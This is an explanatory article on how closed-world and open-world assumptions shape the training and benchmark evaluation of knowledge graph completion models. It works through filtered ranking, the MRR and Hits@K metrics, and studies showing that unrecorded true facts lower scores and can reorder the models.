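# Closed-World and Open-World Assumptions in Evaluating Models on Knowledge Graphs

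## What do the two assumptions say, and why do knowledge graphs force a choice between them?

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity). In (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw), the relation birthPlace links a person to a city. Entities can be almost anything with a name, including people, cities, prizes and films. The tail of one triple is often the head of another, so the triples form a network. Volunteers write much of Wikidata, programs build YAGO and DBpedia mainly from Wikipedia, and Freebase, which Google has since closed, combined both methods. Search engines and digital assistants use such graphs to answer factual questions. Companies also keep private graphs, and *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel et al., 2015) reports that Google's held 18 billion facts about 570 million entities.

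The seven triples below show the problem. They extend an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what knowledge graphs leave out. The last two rows, about Curie's student Marguerite Perey and Curie's daughter Irène Joliot-Curie, are new.

| Head | Relation | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | birthPlace | Warsaw |
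| Marie Curie | citizenOf | Poland |
| Marie Curie | wonAward | Nobel Prize in Physics |
| Marie Curie | wonAward | Franklin Medal |
| Marie Curie | advised | Marguerite Perey |
| Marguerite Perey | citizenOf | France |
| Irène Joliot-Curie | wonAward | Nobel Prize in Chemistry |

Nine entities and four relations allow 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 different triples, so 317 are absent from the graph. Most of those are nonsense, such as (Warsaw, advised, Poland), but at least three are true: Curie also won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and both she and her daughter were French citizens. Knowledge graph completion is the task of predicting true triples that a graph lacks. In the usual test, link prediction, a model receives a query such as (Marie Curie, wonAward, ?) and ranks all the entities as possible answers.

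### Reiter's rule and its opposite

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter set out both assumptions for databases that answer questions by logical proof. Under the closed-world assumption, defined in *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977), a simple positive statement is false if it does not follow from the database. This amounts to adding "not P" to the database for every simple positive statement P that it does not prove, then answering questions from the enlarged database. The open-world assumption adds nothing, so a statement is true if it follows from the database, false if its negation follows, and unknown if neither does.

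Reiter's example has four teachers (a, b, c, d), three students (A, B, C) and four recorded facts: a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, most people would answer c and d, which is also the closed-world answer. The open-world answer is nobody, because the table does not rule out that c or d teaches B. To get c and d without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to enter negative facts as well, and even this small database needs eight of them against four positive ones. The closed-world assumption makes those entries unnecessary, but Reiter was explicit that it requires total knowledge of the domain.

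An airline timetable meets that condition. The airline decides which flights exist and enters all of them, so if no entry lists Air Canada flight 103 as connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the flight does not connect them. Reiter thought most applications were like this.

He also found that the rule can produce contradictions. A database containing only "P or Q" proves neither P nor Q, so the rule adds the negations of both, which together contradict the original statement. A graph of bare triples has no such compound statements, so proving a triple only means checking whether it is in the graph. The definitions in machine learning are therefore simpler. *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, a 2020 evaluation of embedding models, counts every triple outside the graph as false under the closed-world assumption and as unknown under the open-world assumption.

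Let G be the graph and G* the ideal graph, which contains every true triple over the same entities and relations. If G has no errors, it is a part of G*. The closed-world assumption is then that G = G*. Under the open-world assumption, a triple missing from G may be true or false, so G* may contain facts that G lacks. According to *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (Yang, Lin and Zhang, 2022), the practical difference is that a closed-world graph contains both positive and negative knowledge, while an open-world graph contains only positive knowledge.

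The example graph lacks the triple (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Chemistry). Under the closed-world assumption, this means she did not win the prize, although she did in 1911. Under the open-world assumption, the missing triple could be true or false.

### Why neither reading fits

Unlike an airline listing its own flights, people who build a knowledge graph copy facts from sources that have gaps. Extraction programs overlook some of what the sources contain, and volunteers run out of time. Freebase made place of birth a mandatory field for people, yet Nickel and colleagues report that 71% of its people had no birthplace recorded. Film entries often list only the leading actors. For some relations, such as hobbies, it is unclear what a complete list would include. Razniewski and colleagues point out that Einstein played the violin, but that no one can say whether his walks or his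 chocolate also count. Wikidata and Freebase are therefore open-world graphs, and the technical standards behind the Semantic Web, the effort to publish machine-readable facts online, adopt the open-world assumption.

That settles the question for looking up facts, but testing a model also requires false statements, and a graph that stores only true ones supplies none. Under strict open-world scoring, a model that labeled all 324 triples in the example true could never be shown wrong. Large graphs have too many possible triples to check by hand. Freebase, with 40 million entities and 35,000 relations, allows more than 10^19.

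Logical rules can prove some statements false even in an open world. If a graph comes with a rule that people and places are different things, then (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Marguerite Perey) is provably false. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, accordingly sort candidate statements into entailed, contradictory and undetermined ones. But such rules mainly exclude absurd statements. They establish that a person marries a person, but predicting which person is much harder.

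Benchmark designers usually make the closed-world assumption and count triples missing from the graph as false. Freebase listed over 450,000 actors and over 250,000 films, and each actor appears in only a handful of them, so an absent actor–film triple picked at random is almost certainly false. But a good model ranks plausible triples highest, and missing facts tend to be plausible, so the absent triples near the top of its ranking are more likely to be true than ones picked at random.

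### Positions in between

Several rules close part of a graph and leave the rest open. The most direct is to declare certain parts complete, such as one entity's answers (everyone Marie Curie advised) or a whole relation. If someone declared the relation advised complete in the example, (Marguerite Perey, advised, Irène Joliot-Curie) would be false, while absent triples about awards and citizenship would stay unknown.

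*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models can follow such instructions. It kept each set of facts fixed and changed only the stated rule for absent facts. Partial closure was the hardest setting. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered 95.6% of all questions correctly, but only 57.0% of those where a declaration of completeness made "false" the correct answer. It often replied "unknown" to these.

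Declarations have to be made by someone, but *AMIE* (Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, 2013), a system for mining rules such as "a mother's husband is usually the father", introduced an assumption that can be applied automatically. Under this partial completeness assumption, if the graph contains at least one triple (x, r, y), it contains every true triple with head x and relation r. If it contains none, the assumption does not apply. Nickel and colleagues call the same rule the local closed-world assumption, citing among others *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues), which describes a very large knowledge base built at Google by automatic extraction from the Web.

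Four absent triples from the example show where the readings part ways.

| Absent triple | Closed world | Open world | Partial completeness | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, birthPlace, France) | false | unknown | false | false |
| (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) | false | unknown | false | true |
| (Irène Joliot-Curie, citizenOf, France) | false | unknown | unknown | true |
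| (Marguerite Perey, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) | false | unknown | unknown | false |

Partial completeness is right about Curie's birthplace, since nobody is born in two cities, but wrong about her awards, since she won more than the two in the graph. The rule suits relations with a single answer. The more answers a relation tends to have, the more the rule depends on the graph's builders having entered either all of an entity's answers or none. Galárraga and colleagues argue that graphs extracted from a single source usually meet this condition. Razniewski and colleagues review evidence from YAGO and Wikidata, with crowd workers' judgments as the reference, that is consistent with the rule suiting single-answer relations. The assumption did very well on birthplace, nationality and gender, but spouses remained hard to predict even for a method that combined several signals.

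In AMIE, the assumption changes a rule's confidence score. Suppose the rule "children share their parent's citizenship" makes 100 predictions. The graph contains 40 of them, 20 concern people for whom it lists only a different citizenship, and 40 concern people with no citizenship listed. The rule's standard confidence is 40/100 = 0.40, because every prediction missing from the graph counts as wrong. AMIE's version leaves out the people with no citizenship listed and gives 40/60, about 0.67. Galárraga and colleagues mined rules from one release of YAGO, checked the new predictions against the next release and samples from Wikipedia, and found far more productive rules with their measure than with the standard one.

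*Start from Zero* (2024) counts an absent triple as false if the graph already links the same two entities by a sufficiently dissimilar relation, and as unknown otherwise. The triple giving Perey as Curie's birthplace is therefore false, because the graph records that Curie advised Perey. The triple giving Curie the chemistry prize is unknown, because no triple links the two. The rule would fail for a director who also acts in her own film. *Type-Constrained Representation Learning in Knowledge Graphs* (2015) uses "local closed-world" in yet another sense, to infer which entities a relation can take from the triples already present. In the example, that would limit the tails of wonAward to the two Nobel Prizes and the Franklin Medal.

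### Another meaning of "open world"

Marie Curie was also a Russian citizen, but the example graph cannot express this because Russia is not among its nine entities. A separate line of work uses "open world" for this kind of gap. Shi and Weninger (2017), in *Open-World Knowledge Graph Completion*, call completion closed-world when the missing triples may combine only entities and relations already in the graph, and open-world when they may involve new entities. They were motivated by the growth of knowledge graphs. DBpedia gained 36,340 English entities in six months, and a model that learns only from links has no basis for predictions about an entity without any. Their model, ConMask, reads text descriptions instead. Given a description of the Indian radio presenter Ameen Sayani, who was absent from the graph, it predicted Mumbai as his residence.

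Shi and Weninger credit the closed-world assumption to Reiter. But in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) listed that assumption separately from domain closure, his name for the condition that no individuals exist beyond those in the database. He included both in his list of the assumptions behind databases.

The term "closed-world" is still used in two senses. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) describes its completion method as closed-world because it keeps entities and relations fixed, although the method's purpose is to find true triples that the graph lacks, which would be false under Reiter's closed-world assumption. Ordinary link prediction also uses a fixed list of entities but allows that facts missing from the graph may be true. These missing facts distort scores even if no new entity appears.

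### Models, training and benchmarks

Four families of models are used for the task. Embedding models learn a vector for each entity and relation and compute a triple's score from these vectors. In TransE, an early, simple example, a triple scores well if the head's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the tail's. Rule-based models apply rules that people write or that systems like AMIE mine. Graph neural networks compute an entity's representation from those of its neighbours. Language models use the names and descriptions of entities, either after training on the graph or through prompts to a general-purpose model.

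Training usually relies on the closed-world assumption too. A model that sees only true triples may learn to accept everything, so developers create negative examples, typically by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with another entity. Replacing the tail of (Marie Curie, wonAward, Nobel Prize in Physics) could produce the triple for her chemistry prize, which is also true but which the model would learn to score low. Testing then penalises the model if it ranks such missing facts high anyway. Some training objectives require only that recorded triples score above the created ones, without treating the created ones as certainly false. Moon (2026) notes in *How Many and How Much?* that a typical set-up draws 128 or 256 negatives for each true triple, and estimates that the risk of drawing a true triple as a negative rises with the number of answers the graph already lists for the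 query. Drawing fewer negatives for queries with many listed answers cut the number of sampled false negatives by over 90%. That figure counts only triples that the benchmark holds back for validation and testing, since there is no list of the other true triples missing from the graph.

Five benchmarks recur in this literature.

| Benchmark | Entities | Relations | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | General facts from Freebase |
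| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | FB15k without its near-duplicate and inverse relations |
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | Links between word senses from WordNet, a lexical database of English |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | WN18 without most of its inverse relations |
| YAGO3-10 | 123,182 | 37 | Facts from YAGO, mostly about people, on entities with at least ten relations each |

Each divides its triples into training, validation and test sets, and none comes with a list of false triples.

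## How is a standard benchmark score computed, and where does the closed-world assumption enter?

A benchmark without false triples can still test a model on true ones it has not seen. Developers set aside some of the graph's triples before training, then check whether the trained model can recover them. The form of this procedure that later work follows comes from *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, the 2013 paper in which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced TransE. They drew 592,213 triples from Freebase to make FB15k and split them at random into 483,142 for training, 50,000 for validation and 59,071 for testing. Developers use the validation triples to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training, and the test triples to compute the published score.

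The test triples stand in for missing facts, but unlike facts that are actually missing, they were recorded. FB15k also keeps only entities and relations with at least 100 mentions in Freebase. Its scores therefore measure how well a model recovers facts about well-documented entities and relations, while many of Freebase's real gaps probably involve less documented ones.

### From a held-out triple to a rank

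Rosemère is a town near Montreal, and YAGO3-10 contains the triple (Rosemère, isLocatedIn, Quebec). Moon, Kang and Ko (2026), in *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, use it to show what happens to a single test answer. The evaluation goes through these steps:

1. Blank one end of the triple. This gives two queries, (?, isLocatedIn, Quebec), whose test answer is Rosemère, and (Rosemère, isLocatedIn, ?), whose test answer is Quebec.
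2. Put every entity in the graph into the blank and have the model score each resulting triple. On YAGO3-10 that makes 123,182 scores per query.
3. Sort the entities from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Remove the other answers that the benchmark already lists as true. This is the filtering step.
5. Note the position of the test answer. This is its rank, and 1 is the best possible. Tied scores need a rule of their own.
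6. Turn each rank into a number and average over all the queries.

FB15k's test set gives 118,142 queries with 14,951 candidates each, or about 1.8 billion scores. Much of the procedure's appeal is that nobody has to check whether any of the scored triples is true.

The average also mixes two different kinds of question. Asking where Rosemère is has very few correct answers, while asking which towns and districts are in Quebec has hundreds. *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li, 2025) scored the two directions separately on a large set of Freebase triples. All four models tested were much better at predicting tails than heads. RotatE, an embedding model that represents each relation as a rotation, reached an MRR of 0.90 on tails and 0.58 on heads.

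### Turning ranks into a score

Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the ranks of the test answers, where n is twice the number of test triples. The three usual measures are:

- Mean rank = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n
- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n
- Hits@K = (number of ranks equal to K or smaller) / n

A lower mean rank is better, and the best value is 1. MRR and Hits@K run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Bordes and colleagues reported mean rank and Hits@10, and MRR became common later.

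Which model scores better can depend on the measure. In an example from Moon and colleagues, model A ranks three test answers 1st, 2nd and 50th, and model B ranks the same answers 2nd, 2nd and 5th. The MRR of A is (1 + 1/2 + 1/50) / 3, or about 0.51. The MRR of B is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 3, which is 0.40.

| Model | Ranks | Mean rank | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 50 | 17.7 | 0.51 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
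| B | 2, 2, 5 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

A scores better on MRR and Hits@1, and B scores better on mean rank and Hits@5. A has the better MRR because one first place adds as much as two second places, while a very bad rank lowers the score little more than a mediocre one. If A had ranked its worst answer 5,000th instead of 50th, its MRR would have fallen only to 0.50, but its mean rank would have risen from 17.7 to about 1,668.

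Metrics also disagree in this way on trained models. *An overview of embedding models of entities and relationships* (Nguyen, 2017) collected published results on WN18RR. TransE had a mean rank of 3,384 and ComplEx, another embedding model, had 5,261, so TransE looks clearly better on this metric, where lower is better. But ComplEx had the higher MRR, 0.44 to TransE's 0.226, and the two were almost level on Hits@10, at 51% and 50.1%. Those figures come from different research groups, which may have tuned their models with different care. However, Moon and colleagues ran six models themselves on WN18RR and found an even sharper reversal. HousE, an embedding model, came last on a score nearly identical to MRR and first on a rescaled mean rank.

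The effect of a missing fact also depends on the measure. A missing fact that scores above a test answer lowers that answer by one place. Under mean rank, this has the same effect at every position. Under MRR, a drop from 1st to 2nd reduces the query's credit from 1 to 0.5, while a drop from 50th to 51st reduces it by about 0.0004. Under Hits@10, only a drop from 10th to 11th matters. MRR is therefore most sensitive to missing facts on queries the model answers well.

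### Raw and filtered ranking

Moon and colleagues trained ComplEx, introduced in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (2016), on YAGO3-10 and gave it the query (?, isLocatedIn, Quebec). It ranked 145 entities above the expected answer, Rosemère. YAGO3-10 itself lists 137 of those 145 as being in Quebec, so the result is less poor than it first looks.

The raw rank is the test answer's position in the full list, here 146th. Bordes and colleagues argued that it can mislead, because if another answer from the training set scores above the test answer, both triples are true and this should not count as an error. Raw ranking even penalises a model for learning its training data, since training teaches it to score those triples high. Bordes and colleagues therefore deleted from the list every other triple that appears in the training, validation or test set. The test answer's position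 in the shortened list, 9th for Rosemère, is the filtered rank, which nearly all later papers report.

That leaves eight entities above Rosemère. Moon and colleagues found that seven of them, including Yamachiche, Maria-Chapdelaine and LaSalle, are in Quebec. YAGO3-10 does not record this, so filtering could not remove them. Without those seven, Rosemère would rank 2nd.

| Entities removed from the list | Rank | Reciprocal rank | Hit at 5? | Hit at 10? |
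|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 146 | 0.007 | no | no |
| 137 recorded places in Quebec (filtered) | 9 | 0.111 | no | yes |
| Also 7 true but unrecorded places | 2 | 0.500 | yes | yes |

ComplEx was right about 144 of the 145 entities it placed above Rosemère, yet its filtered score is about a fifth of what it would be if the graph were complete. Moon and colleagues picked this one query to make a point, so it can't show how common such cases are. It does show that filtering can leave true answers among the candidates counted as wrong. Bordes and colleagues claimed only that the remaining candidates are not in the data set, not that they are false.

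Filtering changes scores substantially. On FB15k, it raised TransE's Hits@10 from 34.9% to 47.1% and lowered its mean rank from 243 to 125. In Nguyen's compilation, ComplEx's MRR on FB15k is 0.242 raw and 0.692 filtered.

Filtering can also change the order of the models. Bordes and colleagues judged that raw and filtered results generally showed the same trends, and TransE did score best on both. But RESCAL, an older embedding model, was fifth of seven on raw Hits@10 for FB15k, with 28.4%, and second on the filtered version, with 44.1%. It had evidently ranked more recorded facts above the test answers than the other models had, and raw ranking counted each of them against it. Similarly, in Nguyen's figures, the embedding model STransE scored slightly higher than ComplEx on raw MRR (0.252 against 0.242) and much lower on filtered MRR (0.543 against 0.692). So the list of known true answers,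 which contains whatever the graph's builders happened to record, affects which model scores best.

The same scoring also determines which version of a model reaches the test set. As is common, Moon and colleagues score each model on the validation triples after every pass through the training data and keep the version that does best. A version that ranks many missing facts highly may be discarded at this stage and never receive a published score. Bordes and colleagues even selected their models by raw mean rank, although they considered the filtered setting a clearer measure of performance.

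### Which assumption does ranking make?

Researchers link this protocol to opposite assumptions. Moon and colleagues write that the field adopted rank-based measures because of the open-world assumption. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues write that mean rank and MRR "operate under the closed-world assumption". In *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020) make both claims. They write that ranking came into use because knowledge graphs are open-world, but that ranking implicitly treats unknown facts as negative.

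In one sense, ranking respects the open-world assumption. Computing a model's accuracy requires a true-or-false label for every triple the model judges, which is why triple classification depends on negative examples. Ranking requires a label only for the test triple, which is true, so nobody has to declare that LaSalle is not in Quebec. ComplEx could have given LaSalle a very high score without lowering its benchmark result, as long as Rosemère's score was slightly higher. A model can likewise give high scores to thousands of unrecorded triples without penalty, as long as the test answers score higher still.

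The closed-world assumption enters when the evaluator counts the entities above the test answer. Let G be all the triples in the training, validation and test sets together, and let G* again be the ideal, complete graph. Leaving ties aside, the filtered rank of Rosemère is

1 + the number of entities e that score above Rosemère and for which (e, isLocatedIn, Quebec) is not in G.

The formula for the test answer's true rank is the same, with G* in place of G. The closed-world assumption is that G = G*, which makes the two ranks equal. Otherwise, they differ by the number of missing facts ranked above the test answer, which for Rosemère is 9 − 2 = 7. For a given model and set of test answers, missing facts can worsen the filtered ranks but never improve them.

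Both camps are right about part of the procedure. Ranking never labels an unobserved triple false, but it moves the test answer down one place for each one that scores higher, just as if that triple were false. Bordes and colleagues' argument for filtering applies here unchanged. LaSalle and Rosemère are both in Quebec, so ranking either above the other is not an error.

Ranking therefore requires less than the full closed-world assumption. The filtered rank is correct whenever no missing fact scores above the test answer, even if thousands score below it. For example, an unrecorded Quebec village in 500th place doesn't affect Rosemère's rank if Rosemère scores higher. But good models tend to rank missing facts high, so this condition is most likely to fail for the models that evaluators most want to measure.

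Ranking scores can't tell models apart without some assumption about unobserved triples. Under a strict open-world reading, placing an unobserved triple above the test answer, Rosemère, is neither right nor wrong. To be consistent, an evaluator would have to remove all the unobserved candidates along with the recorded ones. Only Rosemère would remain on the list, and every model would likewise rank the test answer first for every query.

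The partial completeness rule from AMIE does not avoid the closed-world assumption either. It treats unrecorded answers to a query as false only if the graph has at least one recorded answer. Every test query of the form (h, r, ?) has one, namely the test answer itself, so the rule treats all other unrecorded answers as false and the ranks do not change. Link prediction never includes the queries that the rule would leave open, such as the citizenship of somebody with no citizenship on record. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues object to this for a separate reason. The test assumes that the relation applies to the entity, which somebody completing a real graph would first have to find out.

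Yang and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a model's real strength is its performance on all the true facts outside the training set. Missing facts should therefore count as test answers, not just be removed from the list. LaSalle's own rank would then count toward ComplEx's score, whereas removing LaSalle only stops it from worsening Rosemère's rank. Unrecorded places that ComplEx ranked far down the list would also count and would lower its score, so a score on the complete graph could be higher or lower than the filtered one.

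The effect of the closed-world assumption depends on the relation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out that a rank is meaningful if only one answer can be true, but incomplete if several can, because nobody knows whether the entities ranked above the test answer are also correct. For example, the triple (Marie Curie, birthPlace, Warsaw) gives the query (Marie Curie, birthPlace, ?), which has one answer, so the closed-world assumption does no harm. But the protocol blanks both ends of each triple, and (?, birthPlace, Warsaw) has as many true answers as there are people born in Warsaw. So even if a relation has only one answer in one direction, half of its queries usually run in the other direction, where missing facts can lower the model's score.

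## How many answers marked wrong are true, and does counting them reorder the models?

Seven of the eight entities ranked above Rosemère were true answers, but Moon and colleagues chose that query to illustrate their point. How common such cases are depends on how many facts the graphs lack and how many of those facts models rank above the test answers. Researchers have estimated the number of missing facts for years. Finding how many of them rank above test answers takes more work, because someone has to check a model's top answers one by one.

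### What the graphs leave out

Gaps vary greatly from relation to relation. In the Google count, 71% of the people in Freebase had no birthplace and 75% had no nationality, according to *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016). *Demand-Weighted Completeness Prediction for a Knowledge Base* (2018) reports that Wikidata recorded a father for only 2% of its people in 2016. It also cites research showing that 69% to 99% of entities in popular graphs lack at least one relation that others in their class have. Everyone has a birthplace and a father, but not everyone has a spouse or a doctoral student, so this last range overstates how much is missing.

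Some missing facts cannot affect a ranking, though, because a model can only rank entities on its list. Most people's fathers, for example, are not notable enough to have a Wikidata entry.

People can estimate the share of a graph's triples that are true by checking a sample, and for YAGO the estimate was 95%. A graph's recall, the share of all true triples of some kind that it contains, is harder to measure because nobody has the full list. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, if Marie Curie received 37 awards and the graph lists two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or 5.4%.

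Sometimes a text gives the total. If an article gives the number of Nobel laureates in Physics as 218 and a graph lists 200 of them, the graph's recall is 92%. When no source gives the total, researchers estimate it with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a biologist marks and releases 7 fish, and 40% of the next day's catch is marked. The 7 fish are then probably about 40% of the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 17 or 18.

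On Wikidata, an edit that mentions an entity plays the part of a catch. Let D be the number of entities the graph lists in a class, n the number that turn up in the edits of some period, and f₁ the number that turn up exactly once. The estimated true total is

D / (1 − f₁/n).

Suppose Wikidata lists 800 cathedrals in some region, 500 of them appear in a year's edits, and 100 of those appear only once. The estimated total is 800 / (1 − 100/500) = 1,000, so about 200 are missing. The method is based on the idea that if editors keep meeting the same entities, few others remain. Razniewski and colleagues report that such estimates approached the known total for five of the eight classes tested. The method also assumes that editors draw entities from the world at random, but they surely prefer famous ones, so it probably misses many obscure ones.

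Counting missing triples takes other methods. One compares subclasses to find relations that every member of a class must have. For example, if royal consorts have a recorded spouse more often than women in general, then marriage is not obligatory for women. Relations that pass this test count as obligatory, and an entity without one of them is missing a triple. On YAGO and Wikidata, about 80% of the relations this method identified as obligatory were correct, but it found only 40% of all obligatory relations.

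These estimates for whole graphs do not carry over to benchmarks. FB15k covers only well-documented entities, so its people are much less likely to lack a birthplace. But a well-documented entity also has more facts that could be missing. The United States contains thousands of towns, and a benchmark that lists only some of them will count the rest as wrong answers.

### The sports of the 1956 Olympics

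Yang and colleagues trained BetaE, a model built for queries that combine several conditions, on FB15k-237 and asked it which sports were included in the 1956 Summer Olympics. The benchmark's test answers were swimming and sailing. The researchers checked BetaE's first 30 predictions by hand and found six more sports from those Games.

| Sport | Test answer? | Filtered rank | Rank after correction |
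|---|---|---|---|
| Water polo | no | 1 | 1 |
| Boxing | no | 2 | 1 |
| Dressage | no | 3 | 1 |
| Show jumping | no | 4 | 1 |
| Swimming | yes | 5 | 1 |
| Sailing | yes | 5 | 1 |
| Canoe sprint | no | 7 | 3 |
| Cycling | no | 9 | 4 |

Swimming and sailing share 5th place because filtering removes each one when the other is ranked. All four sports above them were true answers missing from the graph. BetaE's MRR on this query is 20% on the benchmark, and Yang and colleagues put the corrected figure at 82%.

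The 82% is an average over all eight sports, (6 × 1 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 8, because Yang and colleagues count missing facts as test answers too. If they had only removed the missing sports from the list, swimming and sailing would both have ranked 1st and the MRR would have been 100%. The check stopped at the 30th prediction, so any unrecorded sport that BetaE ranked below 30th would lower the 82%.

Like the Rosemère example, this is a single query that shows the problem at its worst. Measuring how much missing facts lower scores on average requires testing on a whole data set.

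### Scoring a sample of Freebase against the rest

Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues ran such a test without asking anyone to judge triples. They trained four embedding models (TransE, ComplEx, RotatE and DistMult) on a random 10% of a large set of Freebase triples, then scored each model's rankings twice with different filters. The first filter contained only the sample, so any triple from the other 90% counted as an error if a model ranked it above a test answer. The second contained the full set, which removed those triples from the rankings.

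They did this on two versions of the Freebase data. Freebase uses extra nodes to record facts that involve more than two entities, such as an actor playing a certain role in a certain film. One version keeps these nodes and the other replaces them with direct links. Across models and versions, the fuller filter raised MRR by between 3.94% and 6.98% of its original value. The results for the version with direct links were as follows.

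| Model | MRR, sample filter | MRR, full filter | Hits@1, sample filter | Hits@1, full filter | Hits@10, sample filter | Hits@10, full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DistMult | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ComplEx | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| RotatE | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Hits@1 hardly changes. It rises only when a test answer reaches first place, so missing facts alone were keeping very few test answers out of first place. The Olympic query, where correction lifted both answers to the top, looks unusual by this measure. Mean rank also changes little, improving by less than one place for all four models.

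The gain in MRR must then come from answers that moved up without reaching first place, for example from 4th to 2nd. The reported ranks leave little room for such gains. With the full filter, 67% of TransE's test answers rank 1st, 17% rank between 2nd and 10th, and 16% rank lower. An answer ranked between 2nd and 10th contributes at most 1/2, and one ranked lower contributes at most 1/11. The highest MRR these shares allow is therefore 0.67 + 0.17 × 1/2 + 0.16 × 1/11, or about 0.77, which matches the reported figure. To reach it, nearly every answer between 2nd and 10th place would have to be 2nd. RotatE's figures leave almost as little room. It would be odd if removing true answers so often left exactly one false entity above the test answer and so rarely left none. Either that happened or one of the columns contains a mistake, so the 4% to 7% figure is less reliable than it looks.

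If the figure is right, it is a lower bound on how much missing facts reduce these models' scores on the sample. The full data set also lacks many true facts, as Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues point out, and a more complete filter could only move the test answers further up the rankings. The sample leaves out nine tenths of the recorded triples, so it has larger gaps than the full graph. The result therefore does not mean that scores on the full set, or on FB15k-237, are at least 4% too low.

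### Judging the top answers by hand

Filters made from recorded facts cannot identify true facts that were never recorded. Researchers who evaluate search engines had the same problem, since nobody can read millions of documents to find every relevant one for a query. The evaluation conference TREC made pooling the standard solution. In pooling, several systems answer the same query, and people judge only the top-ranked documents from each.

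Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-thinking Knowledge Graph Completion Evaluation from an Information Retrieval Perspective*, applied pooling to FB15k-237. The work went as follows:

1. They drew 1,023 of the 20,466 test triples at random, or 5%.
2. Six models (TransE, RotatE, ComplEx, DistMult, RESCAL and ConvE) each supplied their top ten answers to the head query and the tail query of every sampled triple. This gave 21,469 triples to label.
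3. Simple rules rejected answers of the wrong type and extra answers to queries that plainly have only one. That left 12,599 triples for people to judge.
4. Five graduate students looked each one up in sources such as Wikipedia and IMDb. Two judged every triple and a third settled disagreements.

An expert relabeled 200 of the results and agreed with 92% of them. The judges found 1,715 true triples beyond the original 1,023, for a total of 2,738. The added triples are about 8% of the pool and 14% of what people judged by hand, so most of the highly ranked answers that the benchmark counts as wrong really are wrong. But models place few true answers in their top tens, so the added triples make up a large part of what they get right.

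Zhou and colleagues then scored 13 models on the 1,023 triples with the old labels and again with the new ones. They compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if no pairs swap, 0 if half do, and −1 if all do. On MRR, 48 of the 78 pairs swapped and 30 did not, so τ was −0.23. Even when the pool included only each model's top two answers, which added 287 true triples, τ fell to 0.36.

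Zhou and colleagues identify the models only by letter. Three of them are examples here, and their ranks before judging are from the full test set.

| Model | Place before judging | Place after judging | Share of top-ten answers that the benchmark lists as true | Share that only the judges found true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 8th | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| D | 4th | 13th | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| L | 12th | 4th | 5.8% | 6.7% |

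About half of the true answers in each model's top ten were marked wrong. Of the three models, Model L had the fewest recorded answers but the highest total number of true answers.

Missing facts don't explain all of this reshuffling. Scoring the models on the 5% sample instead of the full test set, with the original labels, already changes the order somewhat (τ = 0.79, or 8 swapped pairs). Adding the judged answers also expanded the test set from 1,023 triples to 2,738, and a different test set can reorder the models by itself. The results for one-to-many relations suggest that it did. In such a relation each tail has only one head, as a child has only one father, so a head query like (?, fatherOf, Irène Joliot-Curie) has no missing answers to find. Yet the order of the models on these head queries before judging was almost unrelated to their order afterward (τ = 0.03 on MRR), even though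 only the set of queries had changed.

Every new answer was in the top ten of at least one of the six pooled models. True answers that only the other seven models found never reached the judges and still count as wrong. This bias favors the pooled models, but the models are identified only by letter, so readers cannot tell which ones were pooled or how far the bias moved them in the ranking. The judges' answers also increased the share of relations with many answers. Zhou and colleagues restored the original mix of relations and τ on MRR stayed at −0.21, which ruled out that change as the explanation for the reordering.

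### Per-triple and per-question averages

The usual MRR is a micro-average, in which every test triple counts equally. One query in the sample asks for places in the United States and has two test answers, Valdosta and Concord, so it counts twice. The judges added Manhattan, Boston and Chicago, so it now counts five times. Queries with many answers therefore gain weight as the labels become more complete.

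Zhou and colleagues compared this with a macro-average, which counts each question once and uses only the highest-ranked of its answers. A model that ranks Concord 1st and Valdosta 40th gets full marks for that question, and adding Boston to the answers doesn't change its score.

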